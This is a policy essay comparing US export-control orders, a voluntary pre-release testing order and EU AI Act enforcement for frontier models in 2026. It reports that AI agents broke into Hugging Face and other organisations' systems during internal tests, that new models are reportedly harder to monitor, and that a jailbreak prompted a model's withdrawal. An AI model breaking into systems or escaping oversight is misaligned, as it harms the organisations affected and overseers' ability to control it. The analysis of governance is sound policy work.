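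Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also refuses more harmless programming requests. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was then still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad. Decisions in Washington could therefore cut off European defenders who relied on the newest model and delay their regaining access.

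Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which changes had resolved the Commerce Department's concerns about access by foreign nationals. Other developers therefore couldn't tell how to avoid a similar order.

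### Voluntary testing before release

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed an executive order that relied on cooperation, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

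A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days include about 21 working days, slightly more than the 20 that are appropriate for most evaluations under the European Code, and 14 days include only about half as many. Even 30 days leave little time to fix a serious problem and test again.

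The order states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. A developer can decline to take part, and one with an unusually dangerous model may have the most to lose by volunteering. Companies may call their cooperation voluntary, but refusing has looked riskier since the shutdown because they know the government has stronger powers. In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

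Testing in advance also doesn't guarantee that developers and governments will agree. Anthropic worked with the US government, AISI and others to test Fable 5's safeguards with thousands of hours of attacks before launch, but the government still acted against the model three days after launch. The two sides had never agreed on how bad a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much they let an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. A scale like this would help, though the developers drafting it have an interest in setting a high threshold for withdrawal.

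### European enforcement since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their safety duties. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Many of the requests concerned copyright.

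The Commission did not send the security questions to some leading developers because it had already been in close contact with them, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) explains. Relying on informal contact saves work, but it is harder for outsiders to judge, and a false answer in conversation doesn't carry the same clear risk of a fine as a false answer to a formal request.

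In the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations. Both companies told the Commission about these incidents before making them public. In October the Commission's AI Office judged these voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent the companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In a further request in November, it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

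Formal proceedings may follow. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies and could start that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing their replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as failures of risk assessment even though they happened during internal research. The dispute would then be about whether the provider had properly assessed a model that the Act covers, rather than whether a test is exempt.

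By then more than four months had passed since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Christoph's comparison with the Digital Services Act suggests this isn't unusually slow. The Commission opened its first proceedings against a large platform within months of that law taking effect, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Trade policy could add to the delay, since President Trump threatened substantial tariffs after the Commission fined Google in July under a different law, according to The Next Web.

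### Checking what companies declare

In November three civil-society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the EU's heads of government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They want the Commission to follow up its requests with all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want officials to be able to verify companies' declarations, for example about training compute and test results, because the heaviest duties depend on those declarations.

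The case for verification is strong, because companies estimate their own training compute, choose their own risk limits and report their own results. The AI Office can check a compute estimate against a company's bills, but it has to repeat a test to check the result properly.

The Office would not have to repeat them all. Suppose it randomly picks a quarter of the 48 releases a year assumed earlier for an authorisation scheme, and a team of five spends 20 working days on each of the 12 models. The checks would take 1,200 working days a year, the work of between five and six full-time staff. A unit of about 40 could manage that, though it might struggle to find enough people with the right skills. Random selection would also prevent companies from predicting which of their results officials would check.

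The law seems to allow such checks for systemic-risk models, because Article 92 lets the Office investigate risks without first finding a company's information insufficient. For other models, the Office must first show that the information is insufficient, so it would need a specific reason to doubt a company's answers.

The demand to use every enforcement power should be qualified. Withdrawing a model makes sense when it is on the market and dangerous, but not in response to an escape during an internal test. Fining a company before establishing what happened could also make others less willing to report incidents voluntarily as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Fining a company for concealing an incident would encourage others to report theirs.

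### Duties, voluntary tests and emergency orders compared

| | Standing duties in the EU | Voluntary testing under the executive order | The export-control order of 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks or months; faster with an interim measure | Up to 30 days, before release to trusted partners | Hours |
| Information | Regular reports, then answers on request and access to the model | Access to the model if the developer agrees | Mainly one outside report, as far as is publicly known |
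| Fairness of procedure | Written reasons, at least 21 days to reply before a fine, court review | Developer can decline, but the tests are classified | No published standard and few reasons |
| Reach | Models on the EU market, wherever the provider is based; unclear for internal tests | Developers that volunteer; cyber abilities only | Two models from one company; in practice, all their users |

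The export order was by far the fastest, but officials acted on disputed facts and then spent over two weeks examining them with the company. European officials would probably start with better information, because they receive regular reports on the most capable models. But they could act too late to do the most good, because a model's parameters can leak, or a developer can publish them, within a day.

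Europe's interim measures come closest to combining speed with a fair procedure, but they require signs that a provider has broken the law. A provider might have followed every rule and still have a dangerous model on sale after a jump in capabilities. The Commission could then evaluate the model and request its restriction under Article 93, which doesn't expressly require a breach, but this process would take longer. Legislators could allow a short emergency suspension based on danger alone. It could expire after two weeks, for instance, unless officials gave the company written reasons and evidence that a court could review.

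Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set standards and a process for any power to switch models on and off. Anthropic similarly accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so under a transparent statute based on technical facts. An American statute would still have limited reach. Anthropic reports that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 found in the Amazon test, and the order of 12 June did nothing about that model.
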